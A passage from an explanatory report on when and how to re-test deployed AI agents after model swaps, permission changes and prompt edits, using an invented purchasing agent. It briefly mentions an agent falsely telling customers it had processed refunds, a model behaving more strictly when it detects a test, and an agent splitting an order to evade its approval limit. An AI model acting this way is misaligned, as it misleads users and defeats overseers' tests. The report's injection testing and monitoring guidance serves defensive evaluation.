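Yeon and colleagues then enlarged a pool of 300 tools to 1,300 by adding harmless ones. The bound fell from 0.19 to 0.17 for authoritative-looking tools and from 0.22 to 0.19 for near-copies. The thousand extra tools made little difference, so a full test after each addition would have been mostly wasted. The small falls may be partly due to chance, since a separate comparison gave a bound of 0.16 with only 500 tools. However, the agent already failed more than three-quarters of the trials with the smaller pool, so the bound might fall further for an agent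 that started out reliable.

A full ten-round test takes about 3.5 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. To avoid repeating it after every update, Yeon and colleagues suggest running only the retriever on a fixed set of requests, before and after the update. For each request, a program compares the two lists of tools using the Jaccard distance:

J = 1 - (tools on both lists)/(tools on either list)

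If two lists of ten tools share eight, they contain 12 different tools in total and J is 0.33. The program also counts the requests for which a suitable tool has dropped off the list. The full test runs only if these measures pass a threshold.

Yeon and colleagues propose this two-stage rule without validating it or giving a threshold. One of their results suggests a weakness. When they made sure that a suitable tool was always on the list, the bound for authoritative-looking tools rose only to 0.43, so the agent still chose a wrong tool in more than half of the trials. Comparing lists can't detect such errors. A new model could choose much worse from identical lists, so the comparison is useful only for changes that affect retrieval.

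The purchasing agent has too few tools to need a retriever, but it does search a policy library. When the department adds documents, the company could rerun the searches for its 400 past requests and check whether the relevant policy still comes up. If it does for nearly all of them, and the new documents don't contradict existing policies, the agent would probably still decide those requests the same way. To choose a threshold, the company could run the full test after the first few updates, regardless of the search results, and see how much those results can shift before decisions change.

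### Potential harm, and agents that depend on each other

Narayanan and Nagaraj's risk score combines an agent's potential harm, autonomy and tools, so it helps in judging how bad an error could be. With a harm rating of 5, the purchasing agent scored 14.2, just below Tier 2. If a $10,000 approval limit raised that rating to 7, the score would be 19.0 and the agent would need Tier 2's stricter tests.

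The supplier database would add at most 0.4 to the score, and a new model would add nothing, because the formula has no term for the model. The score therefore estimates how much harm an agent could do, but not whether a change makes that harm more likely. A company can use it to help decide how thoroughly to test a material change, but a company that used it to decide which changes are material would miss both the supplier database and the new model.

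The weights also have odd effects. Narayanan and Nagaraj capped the weighted tool count so that many harmless tools couldn't dominate the score. One agent in their simulation has 60 read-only tools and scores only 9.2. But under the cap, four tools that make irreversible payments count exactly as much as those 60, so the harm rating has to account for the difference.

A change to one agent can also affect others that use its output. Narayanan and Nagaraj map these dependencies and block every agent that relies on a failed one, directly or through other agents. In their simulation of 17 agents at a financial institution, they made the agent that executes trades fail its test. The rule blocked six others, two that used its output directly and four further along the chain. Two of the six were blocked even though they also took output directly from an agent that had passed. The remaining ten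 kept working.

No language models were run, and the number six follows entirely from the invented network. The simulation illustrates the rule but doesn't show how errors spread in practice. A dependent agent might ignore the faulty output or make the error worse, and the rule treats both cases the same.

Suppose the purchasing company also has an agent that forecasts spending from recorded approvals. If the purchasing agent fails a test, it seems sensible to stop relying on those forecasts until someone has checked the approvals. If the purchasing agent passes with a new model but refers twice as many requests to the buyer, the forecasting agent's data still changes. The company should then review whether its acceptance of the forecasting agent covers the new pattern.

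### Small changes that add up

Suppose the purchasing department edits the instructions five times, and each edit makes the agent get two more of the 400 test requests wrong. If the company compares each version with the previous one, it sees a loss of half a percentage point, which is easy to dismiss as ordinary variation. If it compares the fifth edit with the version accepted on 1 March, it sees that correct decisions have fallen from 388 to 378, below the pass mark of 380.

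The same can happen with permissions. Eleven successive 25% increases would raise an approval limit from $1,000 to more than $11,000, even though each increase may look modest.

Changes can also combine. If the company turned on the agent's memory, an instruction hidden in one supplier's entry could affect how the agent handles later requests from other employees. A reviewer who considered the memory and the supplier database separately might miss this.

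Each change should therefore be judged against the last accepted configuration, together with every other change since then. In older draft guidance, the FDA likewise told manufacturers to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared one, however many changes they had made since. In later guidance, it asks them to assess multiple changes both separately and together, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*.

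The purchasing company already stores the hashes and text from 1 March, so making the right comparison takes little work. The company should replace them only when the finance director accepts the agent again. Otherwise, each change she dismissed would become part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Srivastava advises organisations to set a limit on cumulative change but doesn't model how patches accumulate. The purchasing company might rerun its 400 past requests after every fifth edit to the instructions, even if nobody considered any of the five important. Five is arbitrary, and a company with tests that cost little to run could choose a lower number.

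### Five changes to the purchasing agent

The table applies the five questions to changes the company might face in its first year.

| Change | Claim affected | Possible harm | Test that would show it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a misspelled word in the instructions | None that the reviewer can identify | Very little | None needed now | Not material, but counts towards the limit of five edits |
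| The company replaces the pinned model | Accuracy and resistance to hidden instructions | Wrong approvals of up to $1,000 each, some hard to reverse | All 450 original test requests | Material |
| The company raises the approval limit to $10,000 | The limit itself, and accuracy on expensive requests | Up to $10,000 per error, and custom equipment may be impossible to return | Past requests between $1,000 and $10,000, and an attempt to approve $10,001 | Material |
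| The company connects the supplier database | Resistance to hidden instructions | Wrong approvals of up to $1,000 each, possibly many from one attack | Supplier entries with hidden instructions | Material |
| The department adds 40 policy documents | Accuracy | Wrong approvals of up to $1,000 each | Policy searches for the 400 past requests, then the decisions if the results shift | Depends on the comparison |

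Raising the limit means editing only a few digits, but it changes which decisions are correct. The agent used to refer every request above $1,000, and the acceptance test counted those referrals as correct. Under the new limit, the agent has to decide most of those requests itself, and the company has no evidence of how well it would decide them.

The spelling correction is immaterial because it doesn't change what the instructions mean. Replacing "must refer" with "may refer" would be just as short an edit, but it would be material.

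### Whether a new model always needs full re-acceptance

Sources disagree most about how to classify a model swap. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, calls for retesting every prompt because different models interpret the same instructions differently, even though a swap "feels safe" when the instructions stay the same. Narayanan and Nagaraj require suspending the agent until it passes the full tests again, with no exceptions for Tier 1 or Tier 2.

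The NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on the accounts and credentials that software uses, is more lenient. It says a company may not need to repeat the whole approval if only the model changes and the agent keeps the same permissions and data access. It says the company usually should repeat it after adding a tool that can act, for example by sending messages or changing records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes a middle position, under which a new model voids an agent's test results if it "can alter tested behavior". Companies often have to run a test to find out whether a new model can do so.

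The disagreement partly reflects different concerns. Someone responsible for access wants to know what the agent could reach, and a new model doesn't change that. The purchasing system will reject a $1,001 approval whichever model requests it, so the evidence that the limit works remains valid. But permissions can't prevent the agent from approving the wrong $900 request or obeying a hidden instruction. The evidence about those risks came from the old model, and the experiments described earlier give little reason to assume that it applies to the new one.

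The stricter side therefore has the better argument about the behaviour of an agent that acts without review, although the company needn't repeat tests of limits that other systems enforce. Leniency is easier to justify when an agent only drafts text and a person checks every draft, because that person would probably notice a decline before it did much harm.

The time that testing takes matters too. The purchasing company can simply run its 450 requests on the new model. A company with 300 agents on a model that the provider is about to retire may not have time to test them all fully. It could start with the agents that act without review and could do the most harm, and have people approve the other agents' actions until those agents are tested.

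## What to test again, and how to decide

Suppose the provider announces in September that it will retire the purchasing agent's pinned model in 60 days. The company picks the provider's newer version as the replacement. This is a material change, so the finance director needs new evidence before the new version decides any real requests. The old version remains accepted and in use during the tests, so the buyer doesn't have to approve every request. The test results below are invented for this example.

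### Freezing the candidate

The testers first record the candidate, which consists of the new model, requested by a pinned identifier, and the instructions, tools and permissions accepted on 1 March. If the new model does not support an old setting, the testers choose a replacement and record that too. Any later edit creates a new candidate, which needs its own tests.

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes similar record-keeping for a model that filters out false alarms about leaked passwords and keys. GitHub records the prompt, model, test data and configuration for every run, and changes one major element at a time. The purchasing department should therefore keep its current instructions until the testers have tried the new model with them.

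The testers also write down the pass marks before they see any results. Otherwise, whoever wants the new version could pick the measure on which it looks best. Fin's *why not just ship it*, from the maker of a customer-service agent, also recommends choosing one main measure and calculating the sample size in advance.

Finally, the testers need to run the old version on every test case and save its decisions before it is shut down, because they can't run it on new cases afterward. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, uses the retiring model as the benchmark for acceptable quality.

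### Running the same requests on both versions

Both versions decide the 400 past requests from the original test, using the same policy documents:

| Type of request | Requests | Old version correct | New version correct | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office equipment | 200 | 192 | 198 | 1 | 7 |
| Software | 120 | 117 | 118 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety equipment | 80 | 79 | 73 | 7 | 1 |
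| All | 400 | 388 | 389 | 9 | 10 |

The new version gets one more request right overall and easily beats the pass mark of 380. But it gets seven safety requests wrong that the old version got right. Company policy allows each employee one pair of safety boots a year, and the new version approves a second pair whenever the employee writes that the first has worn out.

Real model updates show the same pattern. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small open models. Qwen3 scored 3.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 on school maths problems, but failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. On a harder multiple-choice test, it scored 2.1 points higher but failed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Some of these losses probably don't reflect a lost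 ability, because Qwen2.5 had answered only about 42% of the test's questions correctly and presumably guessed many of those.

A few cases can also distort an average in the other direction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and by 0.300 on one task in that group.

*CASPER* therefore favours tracking groups of related cases, because a single case can fail by chance and an overall score hides too much. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose giving each group its own threshold. For a coding assistant, for example, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may violate security rules. They tried the idea by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code stayed stable between models, but structured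 output often changed. The trial was very small, and they chose their thresholds by intuition.

Checking each group separately also creates more false alarms. If the two versions handled safety requests equally well, at least seven of the eight changed results would be worse with the new version 3.5% of the time. With three groups, the chance of such a result in at least one is about 10%.

The purchasing department rewrites the rule about replacements, and the new candidate gets 78 of the 80 safety requests right. Because the department wrote the fix while looking at those requests, the testers draw 80 new safety requests from the summer. The candidate gets only 71 of these right, or 89%, so the problem is real and the fix hasn't solved it.

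### How many requests are enough

A company might want to know whether accuracy has fallen from 95% to 93%. If each version decides a separate random sample of requests, the number needed per version is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)]/(p - q)²

Here p is the old accuracy and q is the new one. The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a decline, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p to q. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.93, n is about 1,740.

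If both versions decide the same requests, those that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Let f be the share that newly fail and g the share that newly pass:

n = [1.645 × √(f + g) + 0.842 × √(f + g - (f - g)²)]²/(f - g)²

If 4% of requests newly fail and 2% newly pass, n is about 925. Pairing saves this much only because the two versions tend to fail on the same requests. If their failures were unrelated, the company would again need about 1,740.

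With its 400 stored requests, the company would detect such a fall only about half the time. It needs roughly 525 more, which it can take from the 5,000 or so that the agent has decided since March. The buyer has to judge only the extra requests on which the two versions decide differently, about 32 at the assumed rates. The agent either approves a request or refers it, so when the versions make the same decision, both are right or both are wrong. The buyer's judgments show which version is better, and the 400 stored requests, which have known answers, show whether the new version is good enough.

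### Repeating each test

An agent can handle the same request differently each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on a benchmark of 500 tasks. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each combination of model, harness and temperature, and the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't remove this variation.

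Small early differences can grow over many steps. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the fault.

An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent configuration five times, and the agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet on 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

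If s is the standard deviation between runs and d the difference to detect, the number of times each agent must run the whole test is:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × s²/d²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a median s of 1.5 points, so 9 runs are needed to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. They use 1.96 because they test for changes in either direction. Repeating runs only averages out the variation between attempts, so the test still needs enough different requests.

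The purchasing agent is probably less variable, since its task is short. Suppose it always gets 380 of the 400 requests right and gets each of the other 20 right 40% of the time. It would average 388, but a single run would typically score from 384 to 392. The difference between 388 and 389 in the table is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. Five runs per version would narrow the range for the average to about 386 to 390.

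The company should calculate the share of correct runs for each request and compare those shares between versions, rather than count five runs of 400 requests as 2,000 independent cases. According to OpenAI's *Intercom's three lessons for creating a sustainable AI advantage* (2025), Intercom, which developed Fin, used a stricter rule when it tested GPT-4.1, counting a task as complete only if all five runs succeeded. This rule reveals unreliable tasks but needs a lower pass mark, because an agent with an independent 3% chance of error in each run would pass all five only 86% of the time.

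### Testing forbidden actions separately

Higher accuracy on ordinary tasks can't make up for obeying a hidden instruction. GitHub applies a similar rule to its most serious error, suppressing an alert about a real password. A change can advance only if the share of real passwords caught stays within a preset limit, however many false alarms the change removes.

The March test included 50 requests with hidden instructions, and the agent obeyed none. To find the highest failure rate consistent with no failures in n independent trials, the testers can solve:

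(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an agent passes all n trials, the testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That limit is 5.8% for 50 trials, which is a weak guarantee, and just under 1% for 300. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the company would presumably want to fix the fault anyway.

The 300 trials have to be different attacks. If 1% of attacks always succeed, a set of 50 has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and running that set six times to reach 300 trials doesn't change that. Even 300 different attacks cover only the kinds the testers thought of, and a real attacker will look for others.

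AI can help write these tests. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in shopping agents. With AI assistance, their average rate of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But they often accepted the AI's assessment of the results with little change, so a person should check any doubtful result independently. Specialists interviewed for the paper also wanted to be able to repeat successful attacks after a fix. The company should therefore save each successful attack in full.

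The testers add requests that the agent could fulfill by evading its limit, such as the $1,800 order that it could split in two. They run all the requests in a test copy of the purchasing system.

### Shadow running and a limited release

In shadow running, the old and new versions both receive every live request, but only the old version can act. Software intercepts and records the new version's approvals and referrals. Two weeks would give 400 current requests. If the versions disagree on 6% of them, the buyer has 24 to examine.

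Shadow running can't show how people respond to the new version. For example, employees might find that it accepts vaguer justifications and start writing them. For this reason, Fin considers live comparisons the best evidence. OpenAI's *Selecting a Model Based on Stripe Conversion* reports that the team behind the writing assistant HyperWrite chose models by live tests because its offline benchmarks didn't predict subscriptions.

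Next, the new version handles a small share of the work. These are real purchases, so the finance director first signs an acceptance that covers only this trial and excludes safety equipment. Of the remaining 160 requests a week, software sends a random quarter to the new version for two weeks, and the buyer confirms each approval before an order goes out. If the new version handled 3% of requests wrongly, there would be a 91% chance of at least one error among these 80.

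Large companies can begin with a smaller share. Fin first runs a change invisibly, then gives it 1% of conversations and gradually increases the share. For the purchasing company, 1% would be two requests a week.

The company should decide in advance what would make it go back to the old version, such as the agent obeying one hidden instruction or wrongly approving three orders. Going back should require changing only one setting, and someone should test this before the trial begins. Going back won't cancel orders that suppliers have already accepted, so the log must show which version approved each order.

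### How the re-test can mislead

The 80 stored safety requests stopped being a fair test once the department used them to write its fix. A model may also have seen test cases in training, so a good score could partly reflect memory. Bjarnason and colleagues wrote their own harness so that none of their models could have trained with it. DeepSWE-preview scored three points higher in the harness used for its training than in theirs, but with the temperature set to zero it scored about a point lower in its training harness. This is weak evidence that familiarity helped. The company's own requests are probably safer than a public benchmark, as long as its contract stops the provider from training on them, and requests from the past month are safer still.

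A model may also behave differently if it can detect that it's being tested. Invented requests with round prices and a supplier called "Example Ltd" could reveal the test, and the model might then follow its rules more strictly than in normal use. To make the test harder to detect, the testers can put hidden instructions into copies of real requests and mix them into the shadow run. They can also replay last week's live requests in the test environment. If the agent's decisions differ from the live ones by more than its usual variation, the test environment isn't realistic enough. It's uncertain how much this affects routine purchasing decisions.

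Even a fair test case can become out of date. If the price limit for monitors rose from $400 to $500 in July, an agent that approves a $450 monitor is now right but would fail against the March answer sheet. Fin warns that the system a company evaluates won't be the one it is running three months later, and adds newly discovered failures to its next test. Old decisions can also make poor answers from the start. GitHub found that developers close security alerts for many reasons, so a closed alert isn't necessarily a false alarm. Likewise, a buyer may have approved a request as a one-off exception.

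The grading can change too. The company can compare approvals with known answers without a model, but it might use one to grade the explanations the agent sends to employees. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with 3.2 as the grader changed 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30%, although nobody had edited the proposals. The new grader gave 93% of them the same score.

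*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates of models that grade essays, and its measure of agreement clearly changed in four. Agreement rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. The models ran on a hosted service, so changes to the service may explain part of this. Newer graders also aren't reliably better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a robust improvement in only one step between neighbouring models, from the smallest Qwen3 model tested to the next.

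The testers should therefore have the same pinned grader score both versions' explanations on the same day, instead of comparing September's scores with March's. People should also check a sample of the scores. When Fin did this, it found that its graders had scored the agent too harshly on following customers' rules.

### Time and cost

Intercom describes its testing of Fin in unusual detail. It replays a few thousand past conversations through the old and new versions, and its grading models can assess them all in under an hour. It then runs live comparisons for whole weeks, because customers on Mondays differ from those on Saturdays. According to OpenAI, Intercom had results for GPT-4.1 within 48 hours of its release and moved from GPT-4 within days.

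A failed test takes much longer to resolve. In 2024 Fin gave its agent whole conversations instead of summaries, and the agent began telling customers it had processed refunds, which it couldn't do. Fin blocked the release and needed about two months to produce a better version. Both accounts also serve as marketing. OpenAI was promoting its model, and Intercom now sells a similar way to test, compare and roll back changes, described in its *Announcing Evals and Releases*.

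Neither account includes the cost of the tests. The purchasing company would need 9,250 runs to try 925 requests five times on each of the two versions. The runs would cost about $1,100 at 12 cents each, the approximate price per run in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's experiments, described earlier. If the buyer takes five minutes per request, the 136 requests from the comparison, shadow run and trial would take about 11 hours. Preparing the 250 new attacks and the test environment would probably cost more than either the runs or the buyer's time.

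### The decision

The finance director signs, as she did in March. The testers report the results, including what they didn't test, and the head of purchasing says whether the buyer can handle any extra work. Neither should make the decision alone, since the testers don't bear the losses from wrong approvals and the head of purchasing may want the new version. The director has four options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
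|---|---|---|
| Accept the new version | It passes in every group and takes no forbidden action | Rare failures may remain |
| Accept it with narrower permissions | It fails only on work that another system can block | The buyer does that work |
| Keep the old version | The new one fails and the old one is still available | The company must test again before the retirement date |
| Stop the agent | The new version fails badly and the old one is gone or has the same fault | The buyer decides every request |

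She accepts the new version for office equipment and software. The purchasing system will reject any approval of safety equipment from the agent's account. About 40 requests a week go to the buyer, who spends a little over three hours on them.

While both versions are available, a company could send only the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu sent 10% of test cases to the old version in three experiments. Accuracy rose clearly in one, by 1.8 points on 164 coding problems, and stayed the same or fell slightly in the others. They also chose how to identify risky cases after seeing the results, so this is hardly a dependable alternative to fixing the new version.

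Once the director signs, the company replaces the stored hashes and collects new monitoring baselines. Narayanan and Nagaraj would also discard the recent reasoning samples from the old model. Comparing the new model with the old baseline could cause false alarms or make the monitoring seem to work when it no longer does.

Many developers leave this too late. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of open-source applications on GitHub, estimates that developers made 82% of the switches away from retired models after the shutdown date, when the applications had already started failing. Some of these projects may have had few users, so companies may do better. The code change was often small, with a median of six added lines for applications that relied only on prompts.

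An approaching deadline is no reason to accept a new version that still fails. The company can ask about paid access to the old model, or test another provider's model, which would also need the full set of tests. It can also let the new version write recommendations while the buyer makes every decision. If the recommendations are poor too, the company can stop the agent. The buyer would then spend about 17 hours a week on 200 requests, at five minutes each, which is inconvenient but manageable while the testers finish.

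## What change triggers miss, and why periodic checks remain

Every re-test described so far began after a person or program detected a change. A check on a set date doesn't depend on detection. Scheduled checks alone handle known changes badly, as the earlier calculations showed, but a company that relies only on triggers assumes it will detect every change that matters.

### The case for a set date

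Some changes never produce an event that could trigger a review. Suppliers gradually learn which phrases get a quotation approved, employees copy justifications that worked for colleagues, and the buyer who samples approvals reads them less carefully. Nobody edits a file, and little changes from one week to the next. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the same problem with agents that accumulate memories, because their behaviour can shift without any single modification that a provider could specify in advance. It recommends continuous monitoring that feeds into periodic reassessment.

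Routine test scores may also miss such shifts. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) warns that a score can look stable while an agent's memory fills with outdated assumptions or the agent changes which cases it refers to people.

Staff also can't avoid a scheduled check by calling a change minor. If the purchasing department describes a new rule as a correction, the finance director may never order a test, but the full check scheduled for 1 March still takes place. It can also reveal the combined effect of small changes that she dismissed one at a time.

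Fixed dates also make planning easier. Validating a risk model at a financial institution typically takes one to three months, according to PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025), so a company has to book testers well ahead. PwC compares periodic monitoring of agents with annual vehicle inspections. The comparison fits in that brakes wear out even if nobody modifies the car, but few companies know how fast an agent's performance changes, even roughly, as mechanics do with brake wear. PwC also has a risk-modelling practice that could benefit from regular validation.

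Specialists haven't settled how to choose between scheduled and event-driven checks. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that a US government centre held in 2025. Its list of open questions includes one that a participant asked about the factors that should set the pace of monitoring: "Are these factors event-driven or temporal – maybe both?"

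### An agent that changed between releases

The most detailed evidence comes from Zhang and Esposito's study of an agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video at micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. They used a nine-part checklist that included conversation structure, delays and audio quality. The study averages the nine scores into a quality index, reported in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual interviews differ.

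The company logged three releases that affected the agent's behaviour. The index rose by 0.20 around the 12 April release, stayed level around the 16 July release and rose by 0.12 around the 29 July release. Critical failures, mostly sound and picture going out of sync, also rose by 4.7 percentage points around the April release, so the agent apparently failed critically more often even though its average performance improved.

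Adjusted for differences between reviewers, the index rose by 0.53 over the whole period. The largest step, 0.34, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the latest release, and nothing in the release log explains it. When Zhang and Esposito set aside the intervals that contained releases, the typical weekly movement hardly changed, from 0.075 to 0.086. When they also set aside the late-May step, their estimate fell to zero, although with so few batches the true figure could be as high as 0.151. The index therefore seems to have moved in a few steps, mostly between releases. These changes were an improvement overall, but the release log would not have shown a decline either.

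Zhang and Esposito give three possible causes. Someone may have changed settings or instructions stored outside the code repository. The provider may have updated the model behind its fixed name. Or the cause may be a change in the mix of interviews, since software jobs accounted for 17% of them in March and 27% in May. The data don't show which of these was the cause, or rule out that the April release took weeks to have its full effect.

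The study shows how much a release log can miss. A full set of triggers would probably have missed less, because a complete configuration manifest could have revealed the changed settings, regular probes might have detected a new model, and the request log would have shown a different mix of jobs.

Zhang and Esposito also estimate how long a result stays useful. Let P be the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the company's estimate just after a check, and q the variance that unexplained movement adds each week. After s weeks, the total is P + qs. It reaches D², where D is the size of change the company cares about, after:

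s = (D² - P)/q

For the interview agent, q is 0.086², or about 0.0074, and P is small. If D is 0.20, which was the effect of the April release, s is about five weeks. By then, the company could no longer tell whether a change that large had occurred. The 95% range for the drift rate gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks for s. Because the index moved in steps, the estimate is a rough guide to the age at which evidence becomes unreliable, not a forecast of gradual decay.

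The study is also limited to one agent at one firm over five months. A fault sometimes overwrote recordings when an applicant reconnected, so some apparent agent failures may have been recording failures. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which fits the rise in the index, but the mix of applicants was also changing. Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the checks caused the improvement, because the company had no unchecked agent for comparison.

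### When the reviewers change

Periodic checks can also mislead if different people do the scoring. One reviewer scored interviews in every batch of the study, and a second joined on 21 May. On the same batches, the second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's, which is more than the agent improved over five months. The raw scores showed almost no trend because the stricter reviewer joined while the agent was getting better.

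The newcomer wasn't stricter about everything. He flagged critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for his colleague. The two largely agreed on whether the video had frozen, but were 1.40 standard deviations apart on delays, where they had to judge when a pause was too long. Correcting every score for strictness by the same amount would therefore have left errors in both directions.

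Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers from the agent only because both scored interviews from the same batches. Their adjustment assumes a constant gap between the two, but the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 and was smallest on 1 June, just after the unexplained step. A correction of 0.79 would have raised that batch's estimate by roughly 0.13, so the adjustment might explain part of the step but probably not most of it.

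The purchasing company could have the same problem when its buyer goes on holiday. If the buyer overturns 3% of approvals and a stricter replacement overturns 6%, the chance of more than two overturned approvals in a weekly sample of 20 rises from 2% to about 12%. The check would then raise an alarm about every nine weeks instead of once a year, even if the agent hadn't changed. Having both people judge some of the same approvals before the handover would show how much they differ.

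A checklist can also miss what has gone wrong. In tests of unreleased versions of the interview agent, the average overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist scores barely moved. An alarm based only on the checklist would probably not have gone off. A periodic check should therefore include an open judgement of quality as well as the fixed questions.

### Untested time when triggers miss changes

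The earlier formula for untested time can be extended to triggers that miss some changes. If the triggers have an 80% chance of catching each of the purchasing agent's four material changes a year, and each triggered test covers the whole agent, the agent is untested 20% of the time.

But the company has good reasons to test only what a change affects, as with the supplier database. With such partial tests, a missed change stays untested until the next full test. The company misses 0.8 changes a year on average, so if it runs a full test once a year, the untested share is:

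U = 1 - (1 - exp(-0.8))/0.8 = 0.31

That is 31% of the time. If the company never ran a full test, the agent would have a 55% chance of containing at least one untested change after a year and an 80% chance after two.

More frequent full checks reduce the untested share in both cases:

| Full checks on set dates | Untested share if triggered tests cover the whole agent | Untested share if they cover only the changed part |
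|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | Rises towards 100% |
| Annual | 15% | 31% |
| Twice a year | 11% | 18% |
| Quarterly | 7% | 9% |
| Monthly | 3% | 3% |

If the company runs full tests every quarter, it makes little difference whether triggered tests are full or partial, so it can save money by making the triggered ones partial.

These figures optimistically assume that a full test would expose any material change. The purchasing agent's tests include no requests in Spanish, so repeating them every month wouldn't show how it handles those. Nobody can know the 80% in advance either, but periodic checks help estimate it, because when a check finds a difference that no trigger explains, the company has discovered a change it missed.

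### How often to check

Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for the best interval between checks. In it, c is the cost of a check, k is the weekly loss per unit of variance in the company's estimate of the agent's quality, and q, as before, is the variance that unexplained drift adds each week.

If the company checks every h weeks, it spends c/h a week on checks. The variance from drift grows from zero to qh between checks and averages qh/2, so drift costs kqh/2 a week. The sum of the two costs is lowest when they are equal, which happens at:

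h = √(2c/(kq))

The approach comes from factory quality control. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) traces it to Duncan, who published the first cost model for a control chart in 1956. A control chart is a graph that shows when a production process needs attention.

An invented example for the purchasing agent measures quality by the percentage of requests it decides wrongly. Unexplained drift typically moves this error rate by 0.5 percentage points in a week, so q is 0.25. The company loses $50 a week if its estimate is off by one point and $200 if it is off by two, so k is 50. Each check costs $1,000, mostly for people to judge 200 recent decisions. The best interval is then:

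h = √(2 × 1,000/(50 × 0.25)) = 12.6 weeks

The company should check about once a quarter. At that interval, checks and drift would each cost about $79 a week. If a check cost four times as much, the interval would double. If the typical weekly drift doubled to one point, q would quadruple and the interval would fall to about six weeks.

The formula holds only if the sampling error in each check is small compared with the drift between checks. A sample of 200 decisions measures a 3% error rate to within about 1.2 points, while drift over 12.6 weeks is typically about 1.8 points. Allowing for the sampling error shortens the best interval only slightly, to about 12 weeks, but a much smaller sample would make the formula unreliable.

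The loss must also grow with the square of the error, and drift must accumulate at a steady average rate. The interview agent's quality moved in steps, so even a well-chosen interval could leave a sudden fall undetected for weeks. The reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month, but Zhang and Esposito didn't know what the agent's failures cost, so they didn't calculate the best interval for it.

A check is also worthless if the company would do the same thing whatever the result. The reviewers at micro1 produced findings about every two weeks, but micro1 released changes only three times in five months, which may mean that repairs were the bottleneck. The purchasing company doesn't have to wait for a repair, because it can have a buyer approve requests from the day a check fails.

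Companies will rarely know q well, but a moderate error in estimating it costs little. Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends raises the combined cost of checks and drift by only 25%. If the purchasing company's estimate of drift were as uncertain as the one for the interview agent, the best interval between its checks could be anywhere from 6 to 27 weeks. At either extreme, checking quarterly would raise the combined cost by only about 30% over the ideal.

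Large errors in setting the interval between checks can be serious. *ERRAND* (2026) simulated ways of keeping an agent's memory up to date. A schedule based on assumed rates of change scored 68.3% when change was slow but 46.7% when it was ten times as intense, worse than rechecking the memory eagerly. A method that adapted to the changes it observed scored at least 66.5% throughout. Agent memory differs from purchasing decisions, but the result is a good reason to revise the interval as evidence comes in.

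### Alarm fatigue, gaming and tester capacity

Besides missing some changes, triggers can raise too many alarms. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports that repeated alarms that lead to no action can make staff ignore monitoring or switch it off. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that one common measure of drift often raised false alarms when batches contained fewer than about 200 cases. The purchasing agent takes a week to handle about 200 requests.

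Better alert design can reduce the problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) discusses merging alerts that have the same cause and linking each detected shift to its effect on results. For example, when the supplier database changed four items in the purchasing agent's manifest, the owner needed only one alert. A periodic check is a useful backstop because it happens even if someone has switched off an alarm, but it can become a formality if it nearly always finds nothing.

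Staff can game periodic checks as well as change triggers, for instance by postponing a risky edit until the day after a check. Workshop participants in Rao and colleagues' study raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to meet it. They also asked how far anyone can trust a company to monitor its own compliance.

One remedy is to have someone outside the purchasing department pick a random day in each quarter and choose the cases. The uneven gaps between checks would reduce coverage slightly. With partial triggered tests that catch 80% of changes, the agent would be untested 11% of the time instead of 9%, which seems worthwhile to make the check harder to prepare for.

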